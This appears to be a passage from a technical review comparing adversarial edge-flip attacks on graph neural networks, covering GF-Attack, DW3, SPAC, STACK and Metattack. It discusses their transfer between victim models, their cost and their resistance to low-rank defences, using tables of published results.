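In GF-Attack's main experiments, the attacker makes a single flip at each target node, and the damage is the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points. Chang and colleagues published two sets of results. In the 2020 conference paper, the attacker scored flips with the GCN loss when the victim was a GCN or SGC, and with the victim's own loss when it was DeepWalk or LINE. If a flip chosen with DeepWalk's own loss harms DeepWalk, that shows the method can be adapted, but the flip hasn't transferred from another model. The extended version tests transfer much better because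 it uses the GCN loss throughout. That loss doesn't depend on the victim, so all five victims receive the same flip for any one target.

The table shows both sets. "Retrained" means the victim model trained on the altered graph (poisoning), and "fixed" means it kept its clean-graph weights (evasion). The last two columns come from the extended version with retraining. The strongest rival is either A_class or RL-S2V.

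| Graph | Victim | GF-Attack, 2020 | GF-Attack, extended, retrained | GF-Attack, extended, fixed | Random flip | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | −7.60 | −5.56 | −4.76 | −1.81 | −4.10 (RL-S2V) |
| Cora | SGC | −9.73 | −7.09 | −5.23 | −2.01 | −6.54 (A_class) |
| Cora | ChebyNet | – | −9.10 | −4.54 | −2.30 | −8.10 (A_class) |
| Cora | DeepWalk | −5.31 | −9.95 | – | −1.84 | −8.63 (A_class) |
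| Cora | LINE | −13.27 | −9.74 | – | −2.61 | −7.12 (A_class) |
| Citeseer | GCN | −7.78 | −8.47 | −4.14 | −1.57 | −5.42 (A_class) |
| Citeseer | SGC | −6.19 | −9.04 | −5.33 | −1.74 | −6.14 (A_class) |
| Citeseer | ChebyNet | – | −8.06 | −4.96 | −1.92 | −5.96 (A_class) |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | −12.50 | −12.38 | – | −1.44 | −13.24 (A_class) |
| Citeseer | LINE | −22.11 | −10.91 | – | −1.13 | −10.05 (RL-S2V) |
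| PubMed | GCN | −7.96 | −7.06 | – | −2.01 | −5.64 (RL-S2V) |
| PubMed | SGC | −7.20 | −7.20 | – | −2.18 | −6.71 (RL-S2V) |
| PubMed | ChebyNet | – | −7.64 | – | −1.28 | −5.92 (A_class) |
| PubMed | DeepWalk | −7.43 | −7.14 | – | −1.95 | −5.10 (RL-S2V) |
| PubMed | LINE | −14.16 | −13.26 | – | −1.34 | −12.21 (RL-S2V) |

GF-Attack used the same loss against every victim model and beat all its rivals in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was DeepWalk on Citeseer, where A_class did slightly more damage. In the 2020 paper, A_class was also ahead on DeepWalk, by 6.29 points to 5.31 on Cora and by 0.06 points on Citeseer. Its lead there isn't surprising, because A_class targets DeepWalk and has access to labels.

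The 5.56-point drop for GCN on Cora means that one flip per target caused about one extra error for every 18 targets. A random flip did about a third as much harm. The effect is real but modest, and the later results support a smaller drop than the 7.60 points in the 2020 paper. That paper defines the attack with fixed weights, so its figure is more comparable to the extended version's fixed-weight drop of 4.76 than to 5.56. Clean accuracy was 80.20% in both versions, which suggests that the attack or its evaluation changed, not the victim model. At least one table may also contain a clerical error, because the random baseline's drops on Cora are 1.90 for GCN and 1.22 for SGC in the 2020 paper but are swapped in the extended version's fixed-weight results.

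The two sets of results don't show whether the GCN loss or the victim's own loss works better against DeepWalk or LINE, because more than the loss changed between them. After GF-Attack switched to the single GCN loss, LINE's accuracy drop on Citeseer halved, from 22.11 points to 10.91. But the drop caused by RL-S2V also halved, from 20.10 to 10.05, so the experiment itself must have changed. GF-Attack did about a tenth more damage than RL-S2V in both versions. On Cora, DeepWalk lost more accuracy with the GCN loss than with its own, but the DeepWalk victim was also different, with 32 dimensions instead of 128 and one negative sample instead of five.

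SGC has the filter closest to the one in the GCN loss, yet it was not the worst-hit victim on any of the three graphs. That was DeepWalk on Cora and Citeseer, and LINE on PubMed. Neither method uses node features, so they have nothing to fall back on when the links mislead them. (This can't be the whole reason, since random flips hurt them no more than the other models on average.)

Retraining made every attack more harmful except random flips on Citeseer. The difference was greatest for ChebyNet on Cora, which lost 9.10 points when retrained and 4.54 with fixed weights, so about half the damage in that case came from what the model learned on the poisoned graph. ChebyNet may have fitted its filter's coefficients to the altered links.

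Transfer from evasion to poisoning may also depend on how confidently the original model misclassifies the target after the flips. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a gradient attack that looks for the smallest set of flips that makes the model misclassify a target with at least a given confidence. As the required confidence rose, more targets stayed misclassified after retraining, and accuracy on them fell close to zero. The attack was much less effective when the flips were chosen using an ordinary graph neural network and then applied against a model with a defence.

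### Varying the depth

Chang and colleagues found on Citeseer that an attacker doesn't need to match the power $K$ in the loss to the victim's depth. Transfer across depth ought to be the easiest kind, because the filters of a two-layer and a five-layer SGC are different powers of the same matrix. They therefore have the same eigenvectors and differ only in how strongly they suppress the signal along each one.

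The attack did more damage to DeepWalk as the window grew from two to five. Chang and colleagues point out that a wider window brings more distant nodes into the target's embedding. They also suggest that DeepWalk's random sampling makes it more resistant than LINE. This was plausible given the 2020 results, in which LINE lost much more accuracy than DeepWalk on all three graphs. The extended version repeats the suggestion, but in its results LINE lost less than DeepWalk on Cora and Citeseer.

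Their other conjecture, that the nonlinearity between layers protects a GCN, also has mixed support. In the 2020 results, the two-layer GCN lost more accuracy than SGC on Citeseer and PubMed. SGC was less accurate on Citeseer after the attack, at 63.49% against 64.72%, but only because it started lower. In the extended version, SGC lost more than the GCN on all three graphs, though the difference on PubMed was only 0.14 points.

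### The shared-filter explanation

Chang and colleagues argue that edge flips chosen for one model, including those from earlier attacks such as DW3 and Nettack, should also harm others. In their account, the models all process the graph through filters computed from much the same matrix. An edge flip changes that matrix's eigenvalues, which disturbs every filter and so harms every model.

As the derivation of GF-Attack showed, the premise that the models share a common filter is exactly true of SGC and roughly true of the others. The premise that a flip shifts the eigenvalues is true of almost any flip, including a random or a helpful one, so it can't explain why some flips transfer better than others. The argument is weakest where it infers damage in every model from a shift in the eigenvalues.

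For example, when the path becomes a ring, a single shift amplifies a pattern in GF-Attack's version of SGC and removes it in DeepWalk and LINE. Whether either change is harmful depends on whether the pattern helps separate the classes.

Some filters may also be less affected by the shifts than others. *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) starts from the same first-order formula as DW3 and concludes that eigenvalues near the middle of the spectrum change less in expectation than those near 1 or −1. This is plausible because the formula's first part, $2u_iu_j$, can have either sign and tends to average out over random flips, which leaves a part proportional to λ. A model that relies on the middle patterns should then be more stable. But an attacker can look for flips where $2u_iu_j$ is large instead of choosing at random, and in the ring, only the two middle eigenvalues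 move.

The explanation also leaves out the eigenvectors. The rewired path 1-3-2-4 has the same eigenvalues as the original, yet it makes the classes inseparable for a model with one mixing step. *Graph signal processing for machine learning* (2020), a review, notes that Laplacian eigenvectors are known to be unstable when edges change. It also describes a stability result that bounds the change in a graph network's output. The bound depends on the misalignment of the eigenvectors, the size of the perturbation, the smoothness of the filter, and the numbers of filters and layers. Two models that share a graph can differ in most of these factors.

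Features matter too. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) treats the features as random signals $x$ and calculates the expected change in the output of a filter $g$. If $E_g$ is the difference between the filter on the clean and altered graphs, then

$$\mathbb E\,\|E_g x\|^2=\langle C,\;E_g^\top E_g\rangle,\qquad C=\mathbb E[xx^\top],$$

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries of two matrices and add up the results. The matrix $C$ describes which nodes tend to have large or similar values. When the filter is the adjacency matrix, flipping the edge $ij$ gives an expected change of $\mathbb E[x_i^2]+\mathbb E[x_j^2]$. When it is the Laplacian $D-A$, the answer is $2\,\mathbb E[(x_i-x_j)^2]$.

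These two formulas can rank flips in opposite ways. On the path with feature values 1, 1, 0 and 0, removing the edge 1-2 changes the adjacency filter's output by 2 but doesn't change the Laplacian filter's, because the two nodes have equal values. Adding the edge 1-4 changes the adjacency filter's output by only 1 and the Laplacian filter's by 2. An attacker targeting one filter could therefore use the whole budget on flips that don't affect the other. Transfer is more likely between models that filter the spectrum in similar ways, as GCN, SGC and DeepWalk roughly do by giving more weight to smooth patterns.

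Even among such models, a flip transfers only if it changes something that affects their output. *On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter* (2021) studies filters that suppress the jagged patterns, on graphs with communities. Its bound on how much the filter changes need not grow with the number of rewired edges. If the filter is sufficiently low-pass and the rewiring leaves the communities intact, the change approaches zero as the number of nodes grows. An attacker could therefore rewire many edges, and move many eigenvalues in the tail, with little effect on any low-pass model. This suggests that flips that blur the communities are the most likely to transfer.

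Edge flips may transfer for a simpler reason than a shared spectrum. If neighbours usually belong to the same class, a false link to another class misleads any model that learns from neighbours, and removing a true link deprives it of evidence. The random flips in Chang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation, since they lowered the accuracy of all five victim models on all three graphs without any optimisation. A good spectral loss may simply use the eigenvalues to find unusually misleading links.

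Transfer between architectures doesn't follow the shared-filter pattern very well either. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared classical graph networks and found that the most transferable attacks came from GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour and so has no fixed filter. Attacks made on the other models generally transferred weakly. The hardest models to attack were GAT itself and APPNP, which makes a prediction at each node and then spreads the predictions over the graph with a fixed filter. Foth and colleagues found similarly uneven results for graph transformers. Depending on the dataset, attacks made on some transformers worked well against other models, while attacks made on GPS did not transfer to Graphormer, another transformer.

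### When the learned weights are shared

If the graph were all that mattered, an attacker would need only the part of the attack that the graph determines. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* allows a direct test of this, though for changes to node features and not edges. For a GCN without its nonlinear functions, the feature change that moves the output most has a simple form:

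$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;v\,w^\top,\qquad v_i\propto\sqrt{\tilde d_i},$$

where γ is the budget for the sum of squared changes and $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node $i$ with its self-connection. The vector $v$ gives well-connected nodes larger changes and is the same for every model on the graph. The vector $w$ is the combination of features to which the trained weights respond most, so it can differ between models.

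The experiments took $w$ from a trained GCN, measured how much accuracy the GCN lost, and then applied the same change to four other networks: GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. The transfer ratio is the other network's accuracy loss divided by the GCN's. A separate experiment on the GCN replaced $v$ or $w$ with a random vector of the same length.

| Graph | Features | Transfer ratio | Clean accuracy | Correct v, random w | Random v, correct w | Both correct |
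|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | continuous | 97.5–101.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 74.3% | 28.1% |
| PubMed | continuous | 99.5–103.8% | 86.1% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 42.4% |
| Cora | binary | 27–73% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| Citeseer | binary | 20–43% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 62.1% |

Transfer was almost perfect on graphs with continuous features and poor on graphs with binary features. The paper's text gives the binary range as 21–69%, which doesn't match its table. The proposed reason for the difference is that different architectures learn much the same $w$ from continuous features but not from binary ones. All the models share the graph's contribution in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

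The last three columns show that accuracy hardly moved on any graph when the shared part of the attack, $v$, was right but the weight direction, $w$, was random. On Cora-ML, however, using the right $v$ as well as the right $w$ increased the accuracy loss from 11 points to 57. Transfer did not require explicitly separating the attack into two parts. Two ordinary gradient attacks transferred about as well on continuous features and considerably better on binary ones, with ratios from 57% to 92%.

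An attacker who flips edges can do harm without knowing the weights $w$, so DW3 and GF-Attack need not fail just because they don't use them. A random feature change mostly points in directions that have little effect on the model's output, whereas an edge flip brings in the real features of another node, which are the kind of input the weights were trained on. The result is still a warning that a shared graph doesn't guarantee transfer, and *A Separation Principle* leaves the corresponding problem for edges open.

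### Two models built on the same decomposition

Kumar and Mishra tested edge flips in a case that should favour the shared-filter explanation. Two of the six pretrained models they attacked, OpenGraph and AnyGraph, turn a graph into tokens with the same kind of singular value decomposition. If a common spectrum were enough for transfer, flips chosen for one should work well on the other.

The flips transferred only weakly between AnyGraph and OpenGraph. With a budget of 20% of Cora's edges, flips chosen on AnyGraph cut AnyGraph's performance by 34% of the clean value and OpenGraph's by 8.6%, compared with 5.8% for random flips. At a 10% budget, the flips chosen on AnyGraph harmed OpenGraph no more than random flips did. Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger on Citeseer, where flips chosen on OpenGraph cut OpenGraph's performance by 15.9% and AnyGraph's by 9.5%, while random flips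 had almost no effect. Each figure is an average over only two seeds, and the models differ in other ways, since AnyGraph also decomposes the features and sends each graph to one of several expert networks.

OpenGraph and AnyGraph resisted edge attacks even when the attacker had full access to them, losing at most 30% and 47% of their clean performance, respectively, on any dataset. Edits to features or text reduced the performance of the three most vulnerable models by 63% to 98%. Results in the paper's supplement also cast doubt on the spectral attack's fivefold advantage over random flips on OpenGraph. At the same budget of 10% of the edges, the spectral flips in the supplement did less damage than random ones on Cora and Citeseer. They became more damaging than random flips on Citeseer and PubMed at 20%, but never on Cora. Flips that other attacks chose with a GCN surrogate did more harm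 to OpenGraph in nearly every case.

OpenGraph shows this resistance even though its representation is fragile. When Kumar and Mishra altered its tokens directly, the model collapsed after a change of 12% of their size, compared with 48% to 70% for the internal representations of ordinary graph networks. The attacker has difficulty producing the right change by flipping edges. A shift in the singular vectors matters only if it lies in a direction that the rest of the model uses, and a trained network between the tokens and the prediction can absorb much of the shift.

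Kumar and Mishra also ran a rare test of transfer between datasets, using models that represent the text of every graph in one common space. They computed a single vector on Cora and added it unchanged to the node representations of PubMed. An unrestricted vector cut accuracy by 76% on Cora but by only 6% on PubMed, no better than random. When they confined the vector to 16 directions the two datasets share, the drop in accuracy shrank to 51% on Cora and grew to 22% on PubMed. The vector acts on a model's internal representation, so an attacker who can only flip edges has no direct equivalent.

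## How these attacks compare with surrogate-based attacks

The papers that introduced DW3 and GF-Attack don't test them against the best-known surrogate-based attacks. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared DW3 with random flips and simple rules based on degree or centrality. Chang and colleagues left out Nettack and Metattack because those attacks use labels, which GF-Attack's attacker lacks. They didn't apply that reason consistently, since they included A_class, which also needs labels, and RL-S2V, which needs queries. Estimates of how much damage an attacker gives up by not training a surrogate therefore have to come from later papers, most of which introduced their own attacks.

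### Damage from the same number of flips

Lin and colleagues allowed every attack to flip 5% of the edges. They tested the attacks against a two-layer GCN trained with 20 labelled nodes per class on Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and BlogCatalog, a social network with 5,196 nodes and 171,743 edges. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified after training on each poisoned graph. DICE is a rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, and Max-Min alternates between choosing flips and retraining a surrogate.

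| Attack | What it uses besides the edges | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random flips | nothing | 18.9 | 30.9 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| GF-Attack | features | 19.5 | 30.6 | 20.2 | 33.4 |
| SPAC | nothing | 22.2 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 47.8 |
| DICE | labels | 20.7 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| Max-Min | labels and a surrogate | 24.0 | 35.9 | 16.7 | 48.9 |
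| Metattack, Meta-Train | labels and a surrogate | 29.0 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| Metattack, Meta-Self | labels and a surrogate | 42.7 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 59.0 |

SPAC did more damage than GF-Attack on all four graphs, and on each of the two social networks it beat one of the surrogate-based attacks. But Meta-Self was far ahead on every graph. On Cora, Meta-Self added 24.3 points to the error rate and SPAC added 3.8. On BlogCatalog, where SPAC did best, Meta-Self added 31.4 points and SPAC added 20.2.

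Lin and colleagues tested the poisoned GCN on the clean graph, which isolates the harm done to its weights. A real victim would often have to make predictions on the altered graph too, so the table may understate the damage each attack can do, possibly by different amounts.

Xu and colleagues gave attackers a larger budget, 10% of the edges, and tested three victim models. They attacked Cora-ML, Citeseer, PolBlogs and a China Telecom network of 34,210 phone users, in which the task is to find fraudsters. They measured the percentage fall in Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. The table averages the results over the four graphs.

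| Attack | GCN | node2vec | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann's DeepWalk attack | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GF-Attack | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| STACK | 4.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Gradient attack on a GCN | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The abstract of the STACK paper gives a performance drop of 5.5% for node classification and 29.5% for graph classification, in which a model assigns one class to a whole graph. Random flips alone cause most of that drop. Across the 12 node-classification results, the average drop is 6.2% for STACK and 4.1% for random flips. The graph-classification test used two graph networks on two protein datasets and let the attacker flip 20% of the edges. The average drop was 29.5% for STACK and 26.0% for random flips. The graph-classification test did not include a surrogate-based attack.

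Much of STACK's advantage over random flips comes from rescoring the candidates after each flip. A version that scores every flip once, as DW3 does, averaged 4.7% in node classification. Updating the eigenvalues and eigenvectors after each flip raised this to 5.4%, and also recomputing them exactly when errors built up raised it to 6.2%. By contrast, Bojchevski and Günnemann saw no benefit from recomputing the eigenvalues during their attack.

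Their DeepWalk attack did less harm than random flips in all 12 node-classification tests, although it had beaten random flips on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs in their own experiments. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the attack having no information about the victim's type. That can't be the whole reason, because random flips don't use that information either and node2vec is closely related to DeepWalk. A different mix of additions and removals might explain some of the gap. GF-Attack's poor results are easier to explain, because it was designed for one target at a time and Xu and colleagues took its highest-scoring flips across the whole graph.

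CLGA and the DeepWalk attack both work without labels, but CLGA uses a trained surrogate and the DeepWalk attack uses a spectral loss. Zhang and colleagues compared the two, the only unsupervised attacks in their experiments, along with several supervised ones. The victim was GCA, a contrastive model that contains a GCN, followed by a simple classifier. CLGA lowered accuracy more than the DeepWalk attack in all nine combinations of three graphs and three budgets. On Citeseer with 10% of edges flipped, GCA's accuracy was 66.1% after the DeepWalk attack, 53.7% after CLGA and 29.5% after Metattack, which is supervised. The DeepWalk attack left accuracy at 64.4% with only 1% of edges flipped, so flipping more edges did no further harm.

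CLGA had an advantage in this test because it maximises the kind of loss that GCA minimises. It can also use node features, which DW3 ignores. Even so, Metattack, which used labels and a non-contrastive surrogate, did much more damage to GCA on the two citation graphs at the larger budgets.

Attackers without labels come closest to those with labels on PolBlogs. STACK lowered the GCN's Macro-F1 by 5.3% there, compared with 3.9% for the gradient attack that used the GCN itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 10% of edges flipped, GCA was slightly less accurate after the DeepWalk attack (78.9%) than after Metattack (80.1%). This may be because PolBlogs has no node features, so the victim model has little information besides the links. But the most damaging attack in that test was DICE, which uses labels but no surrogate and reduced accuracy to 73.9%.

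### When the victim differs from the surrogate

The strongest evidence for attacking without a surrogate is in the last row of the STACK table. An attack that flips edges by gradient descent on a GCN's classification error worked well against the GCN, but when Xu and colleagues extended it to node2vec and label propagation, it did less damage than random flips. STACK damaged those two victims more than it damaged the GCN.

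Metattack doesn't show the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues poisoned Cora with edge flips from three attacks, then trained DeepWalk and a GCN on the poisoned graph. The table gives their results with 10% of edges flipped. It reports link prediction as AUC, the probability that the model scores a real link above a false one.

| Attack | DeepWalk, node accuracy | GCN, node accuracy | DeepWalk, link AUC | GCN, link AUC |
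|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 55.5% | 63.3% | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| DeepWalk attack | 62.8% | 79.5% | 0.881 | 0.854 |
| CLGA | 63.8% | 76.9% | 0.839 | 0.815 |

Metattack chose its flips with a GCN surrogate, yet it lowered DeepWalk's classification accuracy more than the attack designed for DeepWalk. The difference was less than a point with 1% and 5% of edges flipped. The DeepWalk attack lowered DeepWalk's node classification accuracy more than CLGA did at the two larger budgets, but it lowered the GCN's accuracy less. On link prediction, which needs no class labels and is closer to what DeepWalk's loss measures, the DeepWalk attack was the weakest of the three against both victim models.

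The two papers reach opposite conclusions about transfer partly because they use different gradient attacks. Projected gradient descent failed to transfer in Xu and colleagues' test. Lin and colleagues class it as an evasion attack, whereas Metattack takes retraining into account. Zhang and colleagues also found that GCA's accuracy on Cora was much lower after Metattack (61.7%) than after projected gradient descent (74.0%). STACK's advantage on unfamiliar victims is therefore over one fairly weak gradient attack, and it might not hold against Metattack.

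A mismatch between surrogate and victim can still weaken a good surrogate-based attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* tested PR-BCD, a gradient attack that saves memory by working on random blocks of possible edges, with a GCN as its surrogate. When the victim was also a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack at all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer. Against three other architectures, it did not beat even FGA, a simpler gradient attack. Nettack and FGA weakened less against those victims, so the effect of a mismatch depends on the attack as well as on the surrogate.

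Surrogates do make some attacks possible that a score computed from the graph can't express. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, describe an attacker who adds nodes to the training graph and later asks the model's owner to delete them, as privacy law allows. The owner then removes their influence with a quick approximate update instead of retraining, and the attacker designs the nodes so that this update ruins the model. The attacker can't query the victim or see its parameters. They train a surrogate GNN, use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes, and imitate the owner's update with a single gradient step:

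$$\theta_{\text{un}}\approx\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_{v\ \text{kept}}\ell_v(\theta)-\gamma\sum_{v\ \text{deleted}}\ell_v(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the classification loss at node $v$, η is the step size and γ controls how strongly the update removes the deleted nodes' influence. The attacker can differentiate this formula with respect to the new nodes' features and edges. The experiments add 5% more nodes with up to five edges each, and Zhang, Wang and Wang report significant losses of accuracy after deletion. Deleting the nodes restores the original graph and its eigenvalues, so SPAC's distance would be zero and all the lasting damage is in the model's weights.

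### Adding a spectral term when labels are available

An attacker who has labels doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. Lin and colleagues added the spectral distance $\mathcal D$ to the objectives of existing attacks and maximised

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\beta\,\mathcal D,$$

where β sets the weight of the spectral term. The table gives the resulting change in the GCN's error rate, in percentage points. The first two rows are evasion attacks that use projected gradient descent, one on the cross-entropy loss and one on the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. The others are poisoning attacks.

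| Original attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | +1.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Gradient descent, margin | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Max-Min | +1.5 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Meta-Train | −0.5 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Meta-Self | +6.2 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

The spectral term helped in 18 of 20 cases, and the average gain over all 20 was 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues give no error bars, so this consistency is more persuasive than any single figure. Two PolBlogs entries may contain a copying error. Cross-entropy descent and Max-Min have the same error rates, 16.7% originally and 18.8% with the spectral term, although the first is an evasion attack and the second a poisoning attack. If these figures are right, SPAC alone worked better on PolBlogs than the combined objectives, with error rates of 21.2% in the evasion test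 and 23.4% in the poisoning test.

Lin and colleagues compared the flips chosen with and without the spectral term on Cora, with a budget of 40% of the edges. With the term, the attack added more edges between classes and removed fewer of them. It also pushed the large Laplacian eigenvalues up and the small ones down. The term's benefit may come from the general preference for linking different classes, which an attacker with labels could build in without computing eigenvalues. They didn't test a label-based term of this kind.

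Xu and colleagues combined STACK's score with Nettack and attacked 30 nodes on each graph. The misclassification rate rose from 53% to 57% on Cora-ML and from 60% to 63% on Citeseer, about one more target in each case. On PolBlogs it stayed at 23%. Adding a spectral term seems to improve an attack that already has labels slightly but fairly reliably.

### Running time and memory

GF-Attack was more than ten times as fast as A_class on Citeseer, but this doesn't show that avoiding a surrogate saves time, because both methods estimate changes in a spectrum. Lin and colleagues' timings don't show it either, because they leave out Metattack and the other gradient attacks. On BlogCatalog, SPAC took 353 seconds, its faster approximation 147, GF-Attack 132 and DICE 128. DICE computes no eigenvalues, so much of the time may reflect the software rather than the method. The approximation was nearly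 as damaging as full SPAC, with an error rate of 45.4% on BlogCatalog compared with 47.8%.

Judging by the algorithms, a spectral attack can be much faster than a surrogate-based one, but only if it scores all the flips at once. Metattack and CLGA retrain after every flip, whereas DW3 and GF-Attack need only one decomposition. STACK is in between, because it rescores 20,000 candidates after each flip. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, that means about 56 million eigenvalue estimates for each of 798 flips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLGA could save time by making several flips per training run or by stopping training early, though it would then do somewhat less damage.

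Memory is a problem for both kinds of attack. CLGA computes a gradient for every pair of nodes, and SPAC stores a fractional value for every pair. On a citation network of 169,343 papers in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours, and two of those use surrogates. PR-BCD works on blocks of edges, and SGA, the most damaging of the three, uses only a small subgraph around its target.

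On that network, the full set of eigenvectors that DW3 requires would fill about 115 GB in single precision, and SPAC's fractional values would fill 57 GB. GF-Attack would need under 0.1 GB for the 128 eigenvectors it usually uses. It is therefore the spectral attack most likely to work on large graphs, though surrogate-based attacks have already worked on them.

### How far published rankings survive fair tuning

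*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026, reports 453,461 training runs on six graphs but includes no spectral attack. Six of its seven attacks are gradient-based or otherwise use a surrogate, and the seventh, L¹D-RND, is a simple rule that picks edges by degree and features. The study tunes the victims and surrogates on validation data, repeats each test on five data splits, and includes high-degree nodes among the targets.

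These choices greatly affect the results. Tuning the victim changed SGA's misclassification rate on one architecture by an average of 15.27%. High-degree nodes were much harder to attack, with misclassification rates of 5% to 28% even without a defence. Nettack's usual test protocol selects targets at random or by how confidently the model classifies them, so it may include few high-degree nodes.

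Rankings also depended on the type of graph. Nettack was the best attack on the three citation graphs, where neighbours tend to share a class, and the second worst on two Wikipedia networks, where they often don't. On Squirrel, one of the Wikipedia networks, the GCN misclassified 2.8% of targets after a single flip per target chosen by Nettack, and 70.3% after one chosen by PR-BCD. L¹D-RND had the worst average rank on the undefended citation graphs, but it was the best attack in 37 of 90 tests against defended models. An optimised attack can lose to a rule that needs little computation when the victim model changes, much as the DeepWalk attack lost to random flips in Xu and colleagues' tests.

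The published advantages of the spectral attacks are often small compared with these effects. SPAC beat GF-Attack by about three points on three of its four graphs, and the spectral term usually added less than that. Comparing attacks on the same victim model reduces the uncertainty, but Lin and colleagues used one GCN architecture for every graph, and Xu and colleagues used default settings. Their rankings could easily change if the victim models were tuned or if the attacks were tested on graphs like Squirrel.

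The benchmark also can't replace the missing direct comparison between Nettack and GF-Attack. On Cora, one flip by Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify 33.5% of the targets, about six times the drop in accuracy caused by one GF-Attack flip. But the benchmark counts only nodes that the model initially classified correctly, and deliberately includes some that it nearly got wrong. L¹D-RND reached a misclassification rate of 15.5% on the same targets, so they must be easier to attack than average.

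### Victims that discard the spectral tail

Entezari and colleagues' defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before training. This could weaken DW3 and GF-Attack, which give higher scores to changes in the part of a spectrum that a low-rank approximation leaves out. That part isn't exactly the same for the defence and the two attacks, but a defence that keeps 50 of Cora-ML's 2,810 components discards nearly everything that DW3 measures.

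A little algebra shows why the defence should weaken almost any single flip. Let $V$ contain the $r$ unit-length eigenvectors that the defence keeps, and let $\ell_i=\sum_{k=1}^{r}V_{ik}^2$ measure how strongly node $i$ takes part in them. If the kept eigenvalues are much larger in absolute value than the discarded ones, the share of the squared change that survives a flip between $i$ and $j$ is roughly

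$$\ell_i+\ell_j .$$

The values $\ell_i$ average $r/n$ on a graph of $n$ nodes, so with $r=50$ a typical flip on Cora-ML keeps about 3.6% of its squared size. Flips at hubs keep more, because hubs tend to have large entries in the leading patterns.

A low-rank approximation can also preserve many flips if they form a pattern. Adding 400 edges between 400 separate pairs of nodes gives a matrix of changes whose nonzero singular values are all 1. If the 400 edges instead link each of 20 nodes to each of 20 others, the matrix has two nonzero singular values, both 20. A low-rank approximation of a sparse citation graph would probably keep that block, since it would be one of the graph's strongest patterns.

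Xu and colleagues tested STACK against this defence on Cora-ML, using a GCN. The defence reduced the fall in Macro-F1 from 5.27% to 4.02%, so about three quarters of the damage remained. Deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features reduced the fall to 4.71%, while randomly dropping edges during training increased it to 7.11%. STACK's score covers the whole spectrum, including the large eigenvalues that the defence keeps, which may be why most of the damage remained. The test did not include DW3 or GF-Attack, the attacks that the defence should affect most.

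The test wasn't adaptive either, because STACK chose the same flips whether or not the victim had a defence. An adaptive attacker would compute the score after the low-rank approximation, or look for flips with large $\ell_i+\ell_j$. But the second option favours hubs, and high-degree nodes are the hardest to misclassify, so the attacker might do better to link a poorly connected target to a hub in another class.

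*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes a related defence, GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from a limited number of eigenvectors. With GARNET, the attacks caused an average of 18.9% of targets to be misclassified with one flip and 45.2% with five, compared with 27.8% and 52.2% across the undefended models. GNNGuard, which isn't a low-rank method, reduced the rates to 5.5% and 17.6%. Against GARNET, FGA was the second least effective attack, and L¹D-RND, which uses no gradients or eigenvalues, was the second most effective.
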